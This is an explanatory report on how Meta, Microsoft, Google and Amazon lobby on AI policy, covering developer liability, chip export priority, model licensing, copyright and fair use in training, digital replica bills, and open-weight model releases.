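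In March 2025 comments on the White House's AI Action Plan, Google argued that whoever has the most control over a step in building or using AI should be responsible for that step. It said developers often can't see how a deployer uses their model. Under this rule, the clinic would bear much of the responsibility. That makes sense when a deployer ignores instructions, but less sense when the model has a flaw that only the developer could have found.

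Section 230 is a 1996 law that generally stops people from suing online platforms over what others post. It might protect AI companies too, depending on who "provided" a chatbot's answer. A company could argue that the answer comes from the user's prompt and from text that others wrote. The opposing argument is that the model composes new sentences, which makes the company at least partly their author, and Section 230 doesn't protect a company's own content. Two of the law's authors, Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, have said that it does not cover generative AI. In 2023, Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to write that exclusion into law.

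The filings reveal little on this subject, as Microsoft's reports show. The three reports signed in April 2023, July 2025 and July 2026 all list "Intermediary liability", a general term for the responsibility of platforms and other go-betweens. None of them mentions Section 230 or states a position on it. The 2026 report also lists the GUARD Act, which would keep minors away from AI companion chatbots, and the AI Fraud Accountability Act. It doesn't name the AI LEAD Act, but its "AI Legislation" entry could include it.

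The best place to start looking for a company's position on the AI LEAD Act is the Senate Judiciary Committee, which received the bill. Witnesses' written testimony and letters for the hearing record are more useful than another search of the lobbying reports.

### Where the four companies disagree

The four companies' interests are closest on state laws and differ more on chips and on whether the government should license advanced models. A dash in the table means the reader still needs to look up the company's position, not that the company has none.

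| Issue | Meta | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on state AI laws (2025) | On a list of supporters | Reported to be lobbying for it | On a list of supporters | Reported to be lobbying for it |
| Priority for US chip buyers (2025) | No position, according to press reports | Publicly for | No position, according to press reports | Privately for, according to press reports |
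| Licensing of advanced models (2023) | – | For | Preferred existing regulators | – |
| Developers' liability for how others use a model (2025) | – | – | Wants it limited | – |

The GAIN AI Act would require sellers of advanced AI chips to offer them to American customers before selling to China and certain other countries. It began as part of the Senate's annual defense bill in 2025, but Congress left it out of the final version that December.

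ARI's *Letter to Congress Keep the GAIN AI Act in the NDAA* (2025) supported the bill, arguing that chips were scarce and that backlogs pushed smaller US buyers to the back of the queue. Nvidia, the main seller, called the bill unnecessary interference in the market. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI* objected that the bill covered even the older chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with export rules, and so would restrict sales that posed no security threat.

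Microsoft publicly backed the bill, and officials from Amazon's cloud business privately told Senate staff that they supported it too, according to a press report summarised by Reuters. Meta and Google had taken no position. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and Amazon and Microsoft did not immediately respond to its questions. The Decoder's *Tech giants push for priority chip access through new export restrictions* attributes the account to the Wall Street Journal and lists both companies as backers, without mentioning that Amazon's support was private.

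The companies' commercial interests don't fully explain their split over the bill. Amazon and Microsoft had an obvious reason to support it, since they buy huge numbers of chips for their cloud services. But Google also has a large cloud business, and Meta buys chips on a huge scale too. Google might depend less on Nvidia because it designs some of its own chips, but Amazon also designs some of its own.

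Under a licensing system, a company would need the government's permission before building or releasing its most powerful models. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for such a system in 2023, along with a new agency to run it. That year, Google told the Commerce Department that it preferred existing regulators to oversee AI in their own fields, with a central agency advising them. Both statements are too old to show what the companies want now. The FRONTIER Act would license the outside verifiers instead of the models.

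The word "licensing" in Microsoft's lobbying reports probably refers to software licenses, so it is not evidence either way. It appears in the line "Licensing, competition, trade, and government procurement", which was already in the report signed in April 2023.

### Public support and private resistance

Smith's call for licensing was one of several public statements that made big tech companies seem open to regulation. In a TIME article, *Who is spending the most lobbying on AI policy?*, Henshall (2024) found that companies were often less supportive in private, where they tended to push for permissive or voluntary rules. One congressional staffer told him that tech companies resist any attempt to impose a binding requirement on them.

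Henshall interviewed two congressional staffers, two people from nonprofits and two named experts. The full text, which a forum user called Espiritdescali reposted, attributes the claim about closed meetings to several people who were present or familiar with the conversations. It doesn't identify the companies in any particular meeting or the bills they discussed, and it includes no reply from the four companies. The finding plausibly describes the industry in early 2024, but it can't show that Microsoft, for example, privately opposed the licensing that Smith publicly supported.

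Divyansh Kaushik of the advisory firm Beacon Global Strategies was more sympathetic. He said most companies try to help Congress strengthen national security or the economy, though he added that "the bottom line is important". A company can also sincerely want regulation and still oppose a specific requirement. A reader would need to compare its public and private positions on the same bill to show that it was being two-faced.

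If the press report is right, Amazon supported the GAIN AI Act in private without endorsing it in public. The act would have placed a binding rule on companies that sell chips, but Amazon would mostly have been one of the buyers it helped.

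## What the companies want on copyright and open models

Developers train AI models on huge collections of text, images and music, much of it copyrighted. Meta, Microsoft and Google have all told the US government that they shouldn't need permission to train on copyrighted work. They differ more on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Lobbying reports contain little about either subject, so most of the evidence comes from formal comments, public statements and the models the companies release.

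### Is training on copyrighted works fair use?

To train a language model, a developer copies text onto its computers and adjusts the model until it predicts that text well. Copyright law normally lets the owner of a work decide who may copy it. Fair use, an exception in US law, allows some copying without permission or payment. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much of it the copier used, and the effect on the market for the original.

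AI developers argue that they copy books for a new purpose, since a model learns patterns of language and doesn't normally reproduce the books for its users. Copyright owners reply that developers copy whole works for profit, and that the model can produce songs and articles that compete with the originals. They also say that every unlicensed copy costs them a license fee. Developers call this last point circular, because owners are entitled to a fee only if the copying isn't fair use.

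In June 2025, two federal judges in California disagreed about whether competition from AI-generated books weighs against fair use. William Alsup, in a case against the AI company Anthropic, saw it as no different from competition by people who had learned to write from the same books. He ruled that the training was fair use but that Anthropic's library of pirated copies was not. Vince Chhabria, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, thought a flood of AI-generated books could badly damage the market for human ones. He still ruled for Meta because the 13 authors who sued offered too little evidence of that damage.

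AI companies have faced at least 41 lawsuits over training on copyrighted work, according to Bloomberg Government. Congress could change the law to settle whether such training is legal, which gives both AI companies and copyright holders a reason to lobby.

### What the companies have told the government

The US Copyright Office asked for public comments on AI in 2023. Google compared training to reading a book and learning its facts and ideas, which does not infringe copyright. Meta argued that a licensing system would force developers to track down millions of copyright owners, who would each receive very little because no single work contributes much to a model. Microsoft objected to any rule requiring consent, saying only the few companies that could afford large licensing programs would be able to develop AI. Microsoft is presumably one of those companies, but it would also have to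 pay for the licenses.

Google's comparison works better for what a model learns than for how it learns, because a developer has to copy a book to train a model on it, while a person can read it without copying. Meta's argument about millions of owners is strongest for scattered web pages and weakest for large publishers. In May 2025, for example, Amazon agreed to pay the New York Times for the use of its articles in AI products, including for training.

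Meta and Google raised the subject again in their 2025 comments on the White House's AI Action Plan. Meta wanted an executive order or a similar step to make clear that training on publicly available data is fair use. Anyone can see such data, but much of it is still under copyright. Google asked for "balanced" copyright rules, including fair use and exceptions for text and data mining, and complained of long and unpredictable negotiations with data owners. Meta's request went further because it asked the president to take a side while the courts were still deciding. But an executive order can't change copyright law or bind judges. The plan, published that July, didn't address the question.

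Meta's closest thing to a new argument in 2026 concerns distillation, in which a developer trains a weaker model on a stronger model's output. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, defended the practice in an August essay on the general principle that people should be free to learn from whatever they can observe, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026). The same principle would support training on copyrighted books, but he was writing about AI models, so the remark isn't evidence of a new position on copyright.

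Microsoft's recent reports are much vaguer than its 2023 comments. On copyright, its in-house report for the second quarter of 2026 lists only "Software copyright and related policy issues", which could refer to ordinary software piracy. Amazon's position is the hardest to find. Its report for the last quarter of 2025 lists counterfeits, music licensing and patent reform under the copyright code, but not AI training. Both companies report contacting the Copyright Office, so the office's public records are a sensible place to look for more.

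### Copyright and likeness bills in the reports

All four companies have reported lobbying on the NO FAKES Act. According to Axios, the bill would make people and companies liable for distributing, or knowingly hosting, unauthorised digital replicas, such as an AI-generated song in a real singer's voice. This issue is separate from training on copyrighted work, because a developer could license every song in its training data and still produce a model that imitates singers without their consent.

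The table compares the four companies' reports with one from a music company in Santa Monica, probably Universal Music Group. Meta's report is from the second quarter of 2025, Amazon's from the last quarter of 2025, and the others from the second quarter of 2026.

| Bill | What it would do | Whose report lists it |
|---|---|---|
| NO FAKES Act | Create liability for unauthorised digital replicas | All four companies and the music company |
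| TRAIN Act | Let copyright owners demand training records from AI developers | The music company |
| Generative AI Copyright Disclosure Act | Make developers tell the Copyright Office which copyrighted works they trained on | Google |
| Preventing Abuse of Digital Replicas Act | Tackle deceptive replicas through trademark law | Google |
| AI Foundation Model Transparency Act | Require developers to publish information about their models and training data | Google and the music company |

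The TRAIN Act would let an author subpoena a developer's training records if she believed in good faith that the developer had used her work. Authors who suspect such copying usually can't prove it, because the training data is secret. The major record labels back the bill. Google's, Microsoft's and Amazon's reports don't list it under the copyright code, and Meta's doesn't list it at all, though Microsoft's general entry "AI Legislation" could cover it.

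Here too, some of the bill numbers are out of date. The music company's report lists the TRAIN Act as S. 5379, its number in the previous Congress. It also lists two versions of the NO FAKES Act, S. 1367 from 2025 and S. 4591 from 2026, while Google and Microsoft list only the 2025 version. Google's report still lists the disclosure bill under its 2024 title, with "XXXX" in place of a number.

The record industry, the Motion Picture Association and Google's video site, YouTube, support the NO FAKES Act. YouTube hosts the kind of material the bill covers, but the bill would protect a platform that promptly removes a replica after receiving a complaint. YouTube also depends on record companies for much of its music. The listing alone doesn't show the positions of Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

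### The music and publishing lobby

The Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), which represents record labels, paid outside lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, about as much as Nvidia did. The American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers (ASCAP), which collects royalties for songwriters, paid them more than Apple, Anthropic or the chipmaker AMD did. Both comparisons come from Bloomberg Government and cover only fees paid to outside firms.

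The RIAA's own total is much larger, at $1.9 million for the second quarter of 2025 alone, according to Axios, which put the Motion Picture Association's at $690,000. Meta spent $5.8 million that quarter, but on subjects ranging from child safety to trade. The RIAA's lobbying covered copyright, AI, intellectual property and trade agreements. The RIAA may have spent as much on copyright as Meta did, or more, though neither report gives an amount for copyright.

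Mitch Glazier, who runs the RIAA, told Bloomberg Government that weakening intellectual property protection would mean "giving away American IP to the rest of the world". AI companies also cite foreign competition, but they warn that strict copyright rules would help developers in countries with looser ones. Glazier said the Trump administration had moved a long way on the RIAA's issues between May and December 2025. He was assessing his own lobbying, so his claim should be checked against actual changes in policy.

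Academic publishers are also lobbying through their trade group, the International Association of Scientific, Technical & Medical Publishers, which hired the firm Radius Advocacy in the last quarter of 2025. Its members include publishers of medical research, and people increasingly ask chatbots for medical advice.

### The dispute over open-weight models

Open-weight models aren't necessarily open source, though people often call them that. Open-source software comes with the code and the right to use it for any purpose, while an open-weight release may leave out the training data and restrict how people use the model. For this reason, many people say that Llama, Meta's earlier family of models, wasn't truly open source (Fortune, 2025).

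Supporters say open weights let a start-up or university build on a powerful model without paying its developer for every use. Users can run the model on their own machines, keep their data private and switch suppliers more easily. Outside researchers can also look for flaws that a company might miss or hide.

The main objection to open models is that the developer loses control after release. The company behind a closed model can block a user who tries to plan a cyberattack, and it can fix a dangerous flaw for everyone at once. If the weights are public, the developer can't see what people do with their copies or take them back. Users can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

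In a 2024 essay, Zuckerberg argued that governments and large institutions could use their own AI to stop less powerful people from misusing open models. He wrote that this would work only if everyone had access to similar models, because the larger actors would then have the advantage in computing power. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, told Time that not all large actors are benevolent, and that authoritarian states would probably repurpose models like Llama. Another weakness in Zuckerberg's argument is that more computing power helps only if defenders can act in time, and some attacks are much easier to carry out than to stop.

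The Commerce Department asked for public comments on open-weight models in early 2024. That July, it reported too little evidence to justify restricting them and recommended that the government monitor the risks. It was assessing the models of the time, and today's are far more capable.

### Meta's changing release policy

Meta released the first Llama model in 2023. That year Zuckerberg argued that open models speed up innovation and are safer because more people can examine them. In 2024 he wrote that open source was "necessary for a positive AI future" and would prevent a few companies from holding all the power. By July 2025 he was more cautious, writing that Meta would have to be careful about what it released as AI approached superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

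*Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI* (Griffin and Wagner, 2026) reports that Llama had underwhelmed Silicon Valley. Meta hired a new team of researchers, and in August 2026 it returned to open releases with Muse Glimmer, a model small enough to run on a personal computer. It also promised to open the weights of a version of the larger Muse Spark 1.2. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) adds that Meta's independent board would have the power to approve its safety criteria for releasing models.

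In his essay that month, Zuckerberg asked Washington to lower US barriers to open-source models so that they could compete better with Chinese ones, according to Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that he saw American open models as critical to challenging the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot. This is a stronger argument for the government to support open models than for Meta to release its best model, which a Chinese competitor could also download.

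Meta's current policy is to release some models and keep its strongest ones closed. In October 2026 it released the weights of Muse Spark Open, a model for programming and other multi-step tasks, but not those of the more advanced Muse Wonder. Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, said the company generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance. Kitson contrasts this with Zuckerberg's recent suggestion that it could be dangerous for competitors to keep their most powerful models secret.

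### Microsoft, Google and Amazon on open models

The other three companies make money from open models that others develop. Customers can run Muse Spark Open on Google's and Amazon's cloud services, and Microsoft has offered Llama models on its own cloud since 2023. In 2024 Microsoft published its "AI Access Principles", in which it promised to make both open and closed models available to its customers.

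Microsoft earlier called for the government to license the most powerful models, which would make it hard for developers to let the public download and run them. Google keeps its main Gemini models closed but has released the weights of its smaller Gemma models since 2024. Amazon sells access to its own closed models and to many from other developers. The public comments on the Commerce Department's 2024 inquiry are the best place to start for these companies' detailed arguments.

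The lobbying reports contain little about what the companies want on copyright or open models. Google's report for the second quarter of 2026 covers at least 16 issue codes and has one line that could refer to open models, "Open-source software". Microsoft's has "Open-Source Software Security". Both lines could just as easily be about ordinary software. Meta's report for the second quarter of 2025 doesn't mention open models, and its only reference to copyright is about piracy.

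Reports by outside firms can be vaguer still. The full issue description in one firm's 2026 report for Meta, in the U.S. Senate database, is "Issues related to social networking". Another firm, McGinley LLC (2026), reported $90,000 from Meta for the first quarter. Its report was much more specific, listing uniform federal AI policy and preemption of state laws, but it didn't mention copyright or open models. Meta doesn't mention them in the AI paragraph of its published policy priorities either, although it lists membership of the AI Alliance, a group it founded with IBM to promote open AI.

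### Do the companies' businesses explain their positions?

Any link between a company's position and its business is an interpretation, since the reports don't give reasons. On copyright, the link is simple. All four companies train models, so all four would save money if they didn't need licenses. On open models, their interests differ more:

| Company | Relevant business | Practice on open models |
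|---|---|---|
| Meta | Advertising, with plans to charge for heavy use of its AI | Releases some, keeps the strongest closed |
| Microsoft | Cloud computing and a stake in OpenAI | Hosts open and closed models |
| Google | Advertising, cloud computing and access to Gemini | Releases smaller models, hosts others' |
| Amazon | Cloud computing and access to its own and others' models | Hosts open and closed models |

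Meta fits this interpretation well. Zuckerberg wrote in 2024 that Meta didn't make its money by selling access to models, so giving Llama away wouldn't hurt its revenue. Releasing Llama could also keep Meta from depending on a competitor's model. By August 2026, Zuckerberg planned to let people pay for more computing power through an auction, as he wrote in *The Future is for Everyone*. Now that Meta hopes to charge for its AI, it has more reason to keep its best model to itself. Wang's security reasons may also be sincere, and they would lead to the same policy.

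Google's free Gemma models are harder to explain because they could compete with Gemini, which Google sells access to. One possible explanation is that Gemma is too weak to replace Gemini and brings developers to Google's cloud. But if a company's business can explain both closed models and free ones, knowing its business doesn't help much in predicting what it will ask Congress for next.
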